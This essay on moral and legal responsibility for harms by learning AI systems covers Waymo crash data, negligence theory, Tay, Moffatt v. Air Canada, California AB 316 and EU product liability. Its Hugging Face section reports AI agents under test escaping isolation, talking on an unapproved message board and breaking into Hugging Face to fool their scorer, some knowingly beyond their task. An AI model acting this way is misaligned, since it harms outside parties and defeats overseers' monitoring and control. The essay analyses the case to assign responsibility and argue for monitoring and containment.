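Suppose a self-driving taxi learns to brake for pedestrians over months of practice, and an engineer then copies its software exactly to a second taxi. The two now brake in the same way, so pedestrians are just as safe in front of the second taxi, even though it never practised. If Hick is right that virtue is worth more when someone has earned it, the first taxi's skill might be worth more than the copy, but neither taxi is braver or kinder than the other.

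An inexact copy of a skill may be worse than the original. A system that only imitates recordings of good drivers may respond badly in a situation none of them faced. That is a good reason to let it practise more, preferably in a simulator, but it needs the practice because it lacks a skill, not because it learned too easily.

Hick's view could matter for a machine that was a person in the morally important sense, because its growth might then be good for it. Even so, parents who want their child to become a considerate driver don't let her injure other people so that she learns remorse.

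### When the learner is already safer

Driving is the strongest case for letting a system learn in use, because human drivers are dangerous too. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of US state highway safety offices, complains in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that we have expected automated vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. If automated taxis injure fewer people than human drivers do, keeping them off the road until they are perfect will lead to more injuries than letting them drive.

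In September 2026, Waymo published figures for more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas. It estimates that its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse. Waymo puts the 82% reduction at 841 crashes, which implies about 185 injury-causing crashes for its cars and 1,026 for human drivers.

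Independent evidence also suggests that Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same areas and years. To make the comparison fair, they read each crash report and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. Waymo's rate of crashes that met this standard was 68% lower, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which found 92% fewer bodily injury claims.

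The averages hide differences between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin it was 4% higher, though Waymo had driven too few miles there for this figure to be reliable. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) points out that the average human driver includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted, so the cars may compare less well with a sober, attentive driver. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) accepts that "safer than humans" is better than nothing but calls it an unlivable standard.

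These criticisms are fair, but there is still a case for letting the taxis drive. If the taxis replace average drivers, then the average driver is the right comparison. But companies should keep improving the taxis even after they match human drivers, and a company that could cheaply make its cars safer can't excuse its failure to do so by saying that drunk drivers are more dangerous.

However, the figures show only that having these cars on the road was better than having human drivers, while the argument about learning needs evidence that the cars had to hurt people to become good at driving. The period that Teoh and colleagues studied includes the years when Waymo was expanding from very little driverless driving, and its cars were already crashing less often than people. On this evidence, the public didn't have to accept a period of dangerous driving to get safe cars later.

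Other companies can't make the same claim. Teoh and colleagues note that an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, and that a Cruise vehicle dragged a pedestrian whom a different car had thrown into its path. Without mileage figures, nobody can tell whether these companies' cars were safer overall than the drivers around them.

### Did the people at risk agree, and do they benefit?

Pedestrians never agreed to share the streets with driverless taxis, but they may benefit from them. Waymo reports that its taxis have had 93% fewer injury-causing crashes with pedestrians than human drivers would have had, and 86% fewer with cyclists. If that is right, the taxis make a typical pedestrian in these cities safer. This meets Swinburne's first limit, at least on average, and it justifies the risk to pedestrians much better than passengers' convenience does.

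A fleet of self-driving cars could be much safer than human drivers in general but more dangerous for a small group that meets the cars in an unusual situation, such as children crossing in front of a stopped school bus. We can learn little about the risk to such a group from overall safety figures. Nor can we use those figures to determine whether a human driver would have done better in a particular crash. In one crash that federal investigators are examining, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old child in a school zone and caused minor injuries. A human driver might have hit the child harder or avoided the crash.

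Swinburne's second limit applies here, because a benefit to pedestrians in general doesn't show that this particular risk was necessary. If the taxis can't yet be relied on to stop for school buses, the company could keep them off school bus routes when the buses are running. It would lose some fares but keep nearly all of the safety benefit, and it could go on improving the software, so it would need a good reason not to do this.

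When believers can't find a good enough reason for some evil, sceptical theists reply that we understand too little of how the world works to expect to know whether the evil was necessary for some greater good. *Artificial intelligence and the alienness of God* (2025) argues that even a very advanced AI wouldn't help us know, since its workings would be as opaque to us as the world is.

A developer can't defend itself the way sceptical theists defend God. They can trust that God sees goods that they don't, but a company has no such knowledge to appeal to. If it didn't know of a benefit that justified the risk, it had no good reason to expose people to it.

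## What does a duty of foresight require of developers?

A duty of foresight requires a company to find out what harm its actions may cause and to act on what it finds. If the company did not know about a danger, whether that excuses it depends on why it did not know.

### Blame for harm that nobody had in mind

We often blame people for harm they never thought about. In *Who Knew?* (2009), the philosopher George Sher describes a mother who leaves the family dog in her van on a hot day while she collects her children from school. She gets caught up in a long dispute about a punishment and forgets the dog, which is unconscious when she returns. Many people would blame her even though she never decided to put the dog in danger, because someone in charge of a dog ought to remember it in that heat.

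Her failure is negligence, a lack of reasonable care. A reckless person notices a risk and goes ahead anyway, while a negligent person may not have noticed it.

How much care is reasonable? In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested a rough test in a case about a barge that had broken loose. It is negligent to skip a precaution if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

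B < P × L

Suppose there is a 2% chance that the taxis have a fault that stops them recognising children in Halloween costumes, that the fault would injure ten children, and that we value the loss from each injury at $200,000. Then P × L is 0.02 × $2,000,000, or $40,000. The company is negligent if it skips a $5,000 test that would reveal the fault, provided the fault would be cheap to fix.

This formula is hard to apply to a learning system because the developer may have no idea what the probability P is. But not knowing P doesn't make it zero, and the developer can often find out with a cheap test. The formula also treats a dollar saved by the company as equal to a dollar lost by an injured child. Many people think that those who put strangers at risk should spend more on safety than the formula requires.

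Sometimes a person is at fault for being ignorant. Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) describes a doctor who damages a premature baby's eyes by giving too much oxygen. The doctor thought the treatment was safe, but would have known better after reading a recent medical journal. The doctor meant well when giving the treatment, so we trace the blame back to the earlier failure to keep up with the research. We do the same with a drunk driver who can no longer steer properly but could have stopped drinking.

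Philosophers disagree about whether Smith's doctor is to blame for the baby's blindness or only for not reading the journal. On either view, the doctor is still to blame for something, even though nobody in the room knew of the danger.

### An earlier choice made without a clue

Tracing works only if the person could have seen, at the earlier time, where the choice might lead. Manuel Vargas argued in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005) that people often could not. His best-known example is Jeff, a middle manager who lays off employees rudely and insensitively without noticing it. Jeff became a jerk on purpose at fifteen, because he saw that jerks were more popular with girls. His rudeness traces back to that choice, but at fifteen he had no idea that he would one day lay anybody off. Vargas concluded that tracing explains far fewer of our ordinary judgments than philosophers had assumed.

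John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied in 2009 that Vargas describes the outcome in too much detail. The young Jeff couldn't have foreseen these layoffs, but he could have foreseen that he would treat some people badly if he became a jerk. That seems enough for some blame, though perhaps not much, since he was fifteen.

For developers, the reply holds only when the earlier choice made a recognisable kind of harm more likely. Suppose a student labels a set of street photographs in 2015 for a project on architecture and doesn't bother to mark wheelchairs. Ten years later, a taxi company trains its software on the photographs, and one of its taxis hits someone in a wheelchair. The student had no idea this would happen, just as the young Jeff had no idea about his future employees.

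But the company later chose to use the photographs without checking what the labels covered, when it knew it was building a taxi. Jeff formed his character once and then stopped thinking about it, whereas developers have to decide repeatedly whether to train a system further, release it, update it and leave it running, and they usually know more each time. So we can often trace the harm to a later, blameworthy choice even if the first was innocent.

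Gideon Rosen has a more radical worry. Perhaps the doctor didn't realise that this issue of the journal mattered. Then we have to explain that ignorance by a still earlier failure. Rosen thinks the search must end with somebody who knowingly did wrong, which we can rarely establish. If he is right, hardly anyone is to blame for an accident, whether a company or the mother who forgot the dog. Sher denies that blame must start with a knowing wrong. The demand is also less plausible for people who have taken on a job with known standards. A bus driver who never wondered whether to check the brakes is no less to blame than one who wondered and didn't bother.

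### Delegating to a machine

In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, the philosopher Zoë Porter (2021) traces harm to the decision to delegate a task to a machine. In one of her examples, a care home manager brings in robots that help residents stand up. The developers worked with gerontologists and physical therapists, and the robots adapt their pressure and speed to each resident. A resident then expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside. For no discernible reason, this combination makes the robot pull too hard and too fast, and it wrenches his shoulders and wrists.

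Porter agrees with Matthias that the humans lose knowledge and control in such cases, but she denies that this leaves nobody responsible. Her argument has two steps. The first is about attributability, which means that the harm belongs to someone in a way that makes it fair to judge them for it. She thinks Tom's injury is attributable to everyone who took part in the decision to let the robot act in their place, even if they didn't know or control what it would do. That includes David, who delegated the lifting on the spot, and the people who designed, constrained and approved the robot for that purpose.

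In the second step, Porter sets a low threshold for blame. The people who delegated are to blame if they were negligent. They can also be to blame without negligence if the robot's purpose didn't morally justify the risk it imposed. For her, assessing that risk has to include moral values as well as how likely and how severe an accident would be.

This avoids much of Vargas's objection. People who delegate a task know they are giving up some control and know roughly what the task is. Porter drops the knowledge condition only for attributability. What people knew still matters when we ask whether they were right to impose the risk, which helps answer the worry that dropping the condition just where it causes trouble is too convenient.

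In Tom's case, the robots served a good purpose by helping residents and sparing the staff exhausting work. David may well be blameless. The developers' responsibility depends more on whether the robot ever needed to pull hard enough to injure someone. If it didn't, they could have limited its force, which would have protected Tom without anyone having to foresee the lawnmower.

### What developers have to do

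The developer's first duty is to look for failures before release. Developers should test with the people likely to encounter the system, including those who will try to make it misbehave, and test hardest where a failure would do the most damage. Methods for forecasting failures that no test has yet produced can help. The duty also includes reporting the results to whoever decides on the release, because finding a fault doesn't make the release any safer if that person never learns of it.

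Looking always leaves something unknown, so the developer also has to limit what the system can affect. The limits should be tighter the less the developer knows. The rule of three gives a simple way to work this out for a chatbot. After n clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n. If the developer will accept at most H expected harmful answers a day, the chatbot should have no more than this many uses:

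uses per day ≤ H × n ÷ 3

With 10,000 clean tests and an H of 1, the formula allows about 3,300 uses a day, far below the 20 million of a popular chatbot. If a bad answer could kill someone, the developer might set H at 0.001, which allows three uses a day. The developer would then have to test much more, add another safeguard or keep the chatbot off that subject. The formula assumes that the tests resemble real use, so it is only a starting point. Some other limits, such as a cap on a robot's speed or on how much money an agent can spend, don't depend on counting.

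Someone has to watch the system after release. The harm a fault does depends on how often it occurs and how long it lasts. A fault that produces 50 harmful answers an hour produces 8,400 in a week, but only 50 if someone stops it after an hour. The people watching therefore need the authority to stop the system, or quick access to someone who has it.

Developers also need a way to stop the system. Wiener wanted a handle in the self-steering car, and developers need something similar, such as an earlier version they can restore or a way to switch the system off. They have to meet this duty before release. A developer that gives up the ability to withdraw a system, for instance by publishing its weights, should be more certain beforehand that it won't need to withdraw it.

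Finally, the developer has to repair harm. It should help the people who were hurt, explain what happened, and correct the fault so that it doesn't hurt anybody else. Even a careful developer may owe this, because the duty to repair harm doesn't depend on blame.

These duties can partly replace one another. A company that can't test its robot in snow can keep it indoors when it snows. But repair is a poor substitute for limits when the harm is a death, as is watching when the harm happens faster than the watcher can react.

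### Why more learning means more to do

With an ordinary program, a person can catch a mistake when writing the code, reviewing it, testing the program, or approving it for release. If the program learns its behaviour in training, nobody can catch the mistake by reading the code, and if it keeps learning after release, the earlier tests go out of date. Each increase in learning autonomy removes a chance to notice a problem, and a developer who removes such chances ought to provide others in their place.

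If a frozen chatbot runs for 30 days at its limit of about 3,300 uses a day, and careful monitoring finds no harmful answer, the developer has about 100,000 more clean results and can raise the limit to roughly 37,000 uses a day. But if the chatbot updates itself every night, in ways that might change any answer, each morning's version has no clean results. The developer can run 10,000 new tests every day and stay at 3,300 uses, run many more tests to raise the limit, or restrict what an update can change. All of these take more work than the frozen chatbot needed.

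Porter distinguishes three kinds of machine autonomy: working without direct human intervention, without continuous human oversight, or without explicit human instruction. Learning autonomy is mainly the third kind, and it is most dangerous when combined with the other two. If a robot has no explicit instructions, someone can still watch it and step in. A developer who wants a robot that learns and also works without oversight or intervention gives up all three protections.

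Parents' duties shrink as their children learn, but only because the children take over those duties, as when a sixteen-year-old looks out for cars on the way to school. A developer's duty of foresight does not shrink in this way as a machine learns, because no one else has taken it over until the machine can be held to account as the sixteen-year-old can.

Heavier duties need not push companies towards rigid systems that work less well, because the duties depend on risk as well as on learning. Software that learns which films someone likes can do little damage and needs little monitoring. Where the risk is high, a company can often reduce its duties by removing learning that serves no purpose, such as the robot dog's ability to learn to gallop on its own.

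### Tay

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it. Users taught it to post racist, sexist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours and 96,000 tweets. Some of the worst messages came from a feature that let users make Tay repeat whatever they typed, rather than from learning.

Microsoft at first came close to blaming the users. It told reporters that some of Tay's replies were inappropriate and "indicative of the types of interactions some people are having with it". Two days after Tay's release, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, published an apology. He said the company had built filters, run user studies and stress-tested Tay, but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". He added, "We take full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time."

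Microsoft had some reason for confidence, because its similar chatbot XiaoIce had about 40 million users in China and had caused no comparable scandal. But Tay would be used by a different public on a different platform, where strangers were already known to sabotage automated accounts for fun. A year earlier, Coca-Cola had withdrawn a Twitter campaign after the website Gawker tricked the campaign's automated account into posting lines from *Mein Kampf*.

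The computer ethicists Marty Wolf, Keith Miller and Frances Grodzinsky argue in their 2017 paper on Tay, *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, that developers have a greater burden of care for software that learns and deals directly with the public than for ordinary software. They think the problem arises with such software in general, so a better filter for Tay would not have solved it.

Their criticism is convincing because Lee's phrase "specific attack" describes the failure too narrowly. Microsoft only needed to expect that some people would try to teach Tay vile things, not to predict which users would do it or what they would type. It could have guarded against this by starting with a few thousand invited users, or by letting Tay learn only from conversations that an employee had reviewed. Either precaution would have made Tay less spontaneous, but that seems a small loss.

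Microsoft did better at the later duties. It noticed the problem, was able to withdraw Tay, and did so within a day. The account came back by accident a week later, misbehaved and went offline again. The users who taught Tay to insult people were also to blame, but Lee was right not to reduce Microsoft's blame because of theirs, since the company should have planned for their behaviour.

### The Hugging Face incident

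In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of their hacking ability, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unapproved message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have joined mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could fool the scorer. Some recognised that the attack lay outside their task and joined it anyway.

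Tay learned its abuse from the public after release, whereas these agents had no public to learn from, and the main model behind the attack was never intended for release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces part of their behaviour to training. In a training run that contributed to that model, complicated forms of cheating became more common, and training then reinforced them. Forbidden communication between agents also increased. No customer influenced any of this. OpenAI chose the tasks, rewards and surroundings, so it can't say, as Matthias's elevator company could, that the system changed after a customer installed it. Errors in training usually stay on the developer's own computers, but these didn't, so the duties to limit and monitor a system begin well before release.

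OpenAI was performing one of its duties at the time, since it runs such tests to learn what its models can do and what safeguards they will need. But testing a dangerous ability is itself dangerous, so the developer has to contain the test, as a laboratory has to contain a virus it studies.

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced it to the agents' message board but decided the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, made repairs and resumed testing. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026),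 the company did not know about it for another week.

The leaders who handled the July incident apparently never heard about the first warning. OpenAI says they did not know that the message board existed or what the agents' communication meant. That may excuse them as individuals, but it is a weaker excuse for the company, which had the information and failed to get it to them. Only an organisation can have this kind of culpable ignorance, in which the team making the decisions lacks information that another team has.

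OpenAI also ran these evaluations without the safeguards it uses in its public products and without its automated monitors of the models' written reasoning. In later experiments, the usual ChatGPT set-up made a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems during the same test. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It has since improved them with hindsight, so the older version might have done worse. But it was already using such monitors on many training runs, so it could have used them here too.

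Developers have good reason to remove some safeguards from a test like this, because the test can't measure how well a model hacks if the model refuses to. That doesn't justify removing the monitors, since a monitor that only reads and raises an alarm doesn't affect the model's abilities.

OpenAI's technical report, as Forlini quotes it, says that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's post on the same day says "should have". By writing "should", OpenAI comes close to admitting that it fell short of a duty, whereas "could" means only that an earlier response was possible.

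### Was it "entirely foreseeable"?

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. It also alleges that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A nonprofit had already sued in September, arguing that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. These are still allegations, and no court has decided California's suit. The count of more than 80 would also be more useful with dates, because only losses of control before July could have warned OpenAI.

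"Entirely" is probably too strong. One of the outside investigators, an expert who had just studied the attack, published an essay called *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Their surprise, even with hindsight, is some evidence that the attack was hard to foresee. In the spring of 2026, it would have been strange to expect hundreds of agents to divide up the work of a break-in.

However, OpenAI didn't have to foresee that the agents would cooperate. The precautions it omitted, better isolation and a monitor with someone ready to respond, would have been just as useful against a single agent that cheated by leaving its test environment. The company had known for years that models cheat on tests, and by the end of May it also knew that agents in its own training runs were getting onto the internet without permission. Harm of this general kind was therefore foreseeable, and more so with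 each warning. It is much more reasonable to blame the decision on 27 June to let the evaluation continue than the decision to train the model, because whoever made the June decision had an alert in front of them, while the young Jeff had no warning.

Wijk and colleagues can't settle how much blame that decision deserves, because they investigated the agents' behaviour in the days around the attack and did not examine the earlier training incidents or OpenAI's response. Most of what the public knows about the warnings comes from OpenAI, which deserves some credit for publishing them.

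### Everybody's problem

Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified.

This may have some merit as a complaint about fairness. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said their models hacked real systems during testing. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. A driver who gets a ticket while others speed past may fairly resent it, but he is still responsible for speeding.

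The reply is weaker as an excuse. It might mean that nobody yet knows how to make such agents reliably do what people want. That is true, and it would excuse OpenAI for failing to build a perfectly behaved model, but not for leaving a badly behaved one unmonitored when the company knew how to monitor it. Or the reply might mean that OpenAI was no less careful than its competitors. Judge Learned Hand rejected a similar defence in 1932, after two tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Most other tug owners didn't supply radios either, but Hand held these owners responsible because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device.

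If every major laboratory had identified the problem, then OpenAI had too, so Pusateri's reply is better evidence that the company foresaw the problem than that it should be excused. But he was speaking in November, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed their cases only after the Hugging Face attack, so his remark doesn't establish what the industry knew in June. The case against OpenAI doesn't depend on his remark, because the company's own warnings came first.

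Because companies face the same problem, they also have a reason to share what they learn. METR wants them to log such incidents systematically and to investigate the most serious ones in depth, preferably with independent researchers. A laboratory that kept its near misses to itself would leave its competitors unaware of the danger.

OpenAI has since notified Hugging Face, isolated the model that led the attack, given outside investigators more than a thousand transcripts, and put its largest planned training run on hold. For the most severe alerts, its staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, the evaluation continued after the alert. The new rule rightly puts the burden of proof on the person who wants to keep the system running. It would be unfair to treat the rule as a confession, since that would punish companies for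 improving.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, said in AFP's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026) that OpenAI could point to the lack of any precedent, but later defendants could not. Proving that someone could have anticipated such an incident, he said, "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen".

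## Does the law accept the defence that the system acted on its own?

Companies have rarely argued in court that their AI system, rather than the company, was responsible for a harm. The best-known case in which one came close to arguing this is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of getting their ticket. Moffatt bought flights to Toronto and back and applied within a week. Air Canada refused because its actual policy, explained on another page of the site, did not allow applications after the journey.

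Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called this "a remarkable submission". In his view the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

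The case is weaker evidence about learning systems than its fame suggests. The phrase about a separate legal entity is Rivers's interpretation of an argument the airline never explained. Air Canada also didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so the chatbot may only have repeated sentences an employee had written.

The argument would probably have failed even if the chatbot had been a person. Employers are generally liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work. If someone at Air Canada's call centre had given Moffatt the same bad advice, the airline would most likely still have owed the money, even though that employee would have been a separate legal entity with a will of their own. Rivers also found Air Canada itself at fault because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He saw no reason customers should have to check one part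 of its website against another.

A German court has since reached a similar result about a system that certainly learns from data. In June 2026 it ruled that Google is liable for the summaries its AI writes for people's searches, as the security expert Schneier (2026) describes in *AI and Liability*. Google had argued that users could check the answers themselves and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

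### California bars the plea

*California AB 316* (2025), in force since January 2026, bars defendants from pleading that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm". It applies to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the person suing. These defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of any other person or entity.

If a self-driving taxi hits a cyclist, the taxi company can't defend itself in a Californian court by saying that the taxi made its own decision. It can still argue that the cyclist would have fallen anyway, that nobody could have expected this kind of failure, or that a supplier delivered a faulty sensor. In moral terms, the law doesn't let developers transfer responsibility to the machine, but it does let them plead ignorance.

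In practice, the forbidden plea may be hard to tell apart from the permitted evidence. The manufacturer of Matthias's elevator could say that the elevator changed itself, which sounds like the plea, or that the company couldn't predict the delay, which sounds like the evidence. A judge would probably let the company explain how the elevator came to change, but only to show what the company could have foreseen.

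The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), a staff analysis for legislators, says the bill doesn't create strict liability, which is liability without fault. An injured person still has to prove everything they did before. According to the analysis, the bill removes only a "theoretical defense" that nobody appears to have used in California and that would be unlikely to succeed. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) likewise found no example of a defendant using it successfully anywhere.

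Nobody uses this defence, but the Children's Advocacy Institute, which co-sponsored the bill to ban it, didn't want to wait for decades of lawsuits to settle the question. It complained that courts had taken 25 years to decide that Amazon's marketplace was subject to the same product liability laws as a corner shop.

Two industry groups, Chamber of Progress and TechNet, opposed the bill. Chamber of Progress called it premature because it decided what defendants may not argue while people were still debating when anyone should be able to sue. It also predicted a surge in lawsuits that would discourage investment. TechNet feared that companies would no longer be able to argue about foreseeability, careful design and user error, and so would face strict liability in practice.

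The prediction about investment is hard to believe if the defence was as useless as the committee thought. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce made a better argument when they told the Senate committee that judges might exclude evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The version of the bill that both committees analysed banned the defence without mentioning any evidence that defendants could still use. The enacted law explicitly allows evidence on all three.

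That protection disadvantages injured people. The Assembly analysis quotes another committee's view that the bill was meant to stop defendants from arguing that an AI had acted unforeseeably. Defendants can still argue this under the enacted text, and it may succeed in a negligence case, where the harm must have been foreseeable. California has to address this in its own lawsuit against OpenAI, which is presumably one reason it calls the Hugging Face attack foreseeable.

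### A kitchen robot that learns a bad habit

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, usually called the Product Liability Directive, an injured person must prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. They don't have to prove that the maker was careless. The directive counts software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, so a kitchen knife isn't defective just because it cuts someone.

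Suppose a company starts selling a kitchen robot in Lyon in March 2027. The robot keeps learning in each home, and its software scores it higher for finishing sooner. By September, one robot has learned to leave hot pans at the edge of the counter, where it can reach them faster. A pan falls on a dinner guest and burns her arm.

The guest says that the robot is defective. Under Article 7(2)(c) of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), the court must consider how the robot's ability to keep learning affects its safety. According to the directive's recitals, which explain its purpose and guide judges in reading it, people may legitimately expect designers to prevent dangerous behaviour, and a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". This rules out the defence that people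 who let a learning robot into a kitchen should expect some mistakes.

The company can't escape liability by warning in the manual that the robot may develop unexpected habits. The recitals state that a manufacturer can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect, and the burned guest never saw the manual anyway. The recitals go further than Matthias, who thought the manufacturer of a learning elevator might be responsible for failing to warn its buyers.

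She can't read the robot's weights to prove that they contain a defect, but if she has a plausible claim, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If proof is still excessively difficult, she needs to show only that a defect is likely, and the court will then presume one unless the company disproves it. The recitals give machine learning as an example of complexity that can make proof too difficult. The victim's case is therefore easier because nobody can read what a network has learned, whereas in Matthias's argument the same fact helps to excuse the designer.

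The company next replies that the robot was safe when it left the factory. This is often a good defence, because Article 11(1)(c) excuses a manufacturer if the defect probably arose after the sale. But under Article 11(2) the excuse doesn't apply when the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. Control includes the ability to supply updates under Article 4(5), and according to the recitals the software can be a machine-learning algorithm. Since the company can send the robot new software at any time, it remains liable for what the robot learns in September.

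This might tempt a company to sell robots that it can't update. It could then argue that it lost control in March, before the dangerous behaviour developed. The guest could answer that the robot was defective from the start because it could learn to put hot pans anywhere. Her argument seems stronger, given the recitals on products that can develop unexpected behaviour, but no court has decided such a case yet.

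If the robot's owner had encouraged the habit by praising the robot for being quick, the company would still have to pay the guest in full, because another person's contribution doesn't reduce the company's liability to her. If the owner were the one injured, and had carelessly failed to install an update that would have fixed the problem, the court could reduce the payment.

### The excuse that remains

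The company can also try what lawyers call the development risk defence. Article 11(1)(e) excuses a manufacturer that proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. In the directive, this comes closest to the argument that developers aren't to blame for what they can't predict, but it differs in several ways.

The defence fails if anyone could have discovered the defect, even if the company did not. The recitals refer to "the most advanced level of objective knowledge accessible" and expressly exclude what the particular company knew. Suppose engineers in Osaka had published a paper in 2026 showing that household robots rewarded for speed tend to leave things at the edges of surfaces. The company would lose this defence even if none of its staff had read the paper. Smith's doctor, who blinded a baby after failing to read a medical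 journal, could not have used such a defence either.

The company must also show that nobody could have discovered the *defect*, which is harder than showing that nobody could have predicted the accident. If the defect is that nothing stops the robot from putting hot pans where they can fall, an engineer could have found it by watching a robot practise in a test kitchen, even though no one could have known in March that this pan would fall on this guest. The defence is most promising when the kind of failure is new, as it was when training on insecure code first made a model hostile.

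The excuse can also stop applying while the manufacturer still controls the product. The article mentions knowledge during the period of control as well as at the time of sale, and one of the recitals mentions only the period of control. The most natural reading is that the company has to keep up with new knowledge. Suppose the September accident was the first of its kind, and the company and several newspapers reported it. If another robot drops a pan on somebody in December, the company can't rely on the fact that nobody knew about the risk in March.

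Article 18 allows countries to reject even this defence. They can keep existing rules that make manufacturers pay for undiscoverable defects, or introduce new ones for particular kinds of product if the public interest justifies it. A country could, for example, require the makers of home robots to pay for defects that no scientist could have found.

### What the directive leaves out

Under the directive, only people can claim compensation, not companies, and only for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It doesn't cover property or data used only for work. The guest could recover her medical bills and lost wages, but not the price of a laptop she used only for her job.

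It doesn't cover money that someone loses without any such damage, so a European customer in Moffatt's position would have to rely on some other law to recover the refund. The French site ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise explains that businesses that sell AI agents under their own brand will be liable without fault if an agent injures somebody, but not if it only loses a customer's money. ActuIA reports that the bank JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes.

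Hugging Face couldn't use the directive against OpenAI either, because Hugging Face is a company.

### Is advanced AI like dynamite?

The attack on Hugging Face led to proposals in 2026 for liability that would require neither carelessness nor a defect. The law professor Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, starts from a rule that American courts already apply to activities such as blasting with dynamite. Even a careful crew may send debris somewhere unexpected, so the blasting company has to pay for the damage whatever precautions it took.

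Porcaro thinks that advanced AI fits this description, based on its makers' statements that their models are getting better at breaking into computer systems and that their safeguards are imperfect. He would let victims recover damages from both the company that hosts a model and the person who uses it. Judges and juries then wouldn't have to study the latest research to decide what reasonable care looked like, and companies would have more reason to develop better safeguards.

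Porcaro concludes that developers should pay for the harm, using much the same premise that they use to argue that they aren't to blame for it. Both conclusions could be true. But if a company persuades a court that no amount of care would have prevented an attack, it may win a negligence case with an argument that also supports strict liability.

Strict liability can also change how much of a risky activity a company takes on. Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 tests of hacking agents a year. It takes every reasonable precaution, but each test still has a one-in-a-thousand chance of an escape that costs outsiders $2 million. The expected cost is:

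1,000 × (1 ÷ 1,000) × $2,000,000 = $2,000,000 per year

Under a negligence rule, the careful laboratory pays none of the $2 million that its tests cost other people. If the tests are worth $1.5 million a year to it, it will run them all. Under strict liability it would have to pay the $2 million itself, so it would run fewer tests or find a safer way to run them.

Strict liability may discourage useful safety research as well as reckless experiments. If the tests in the same example also reveal dangers that the rest of the world then avoids, they may be worth another $3 million to the public, and stopping them would be a mistake. But the laboratory can't charge the public for that benefit, so strict liability may lead it to stop them anyway.

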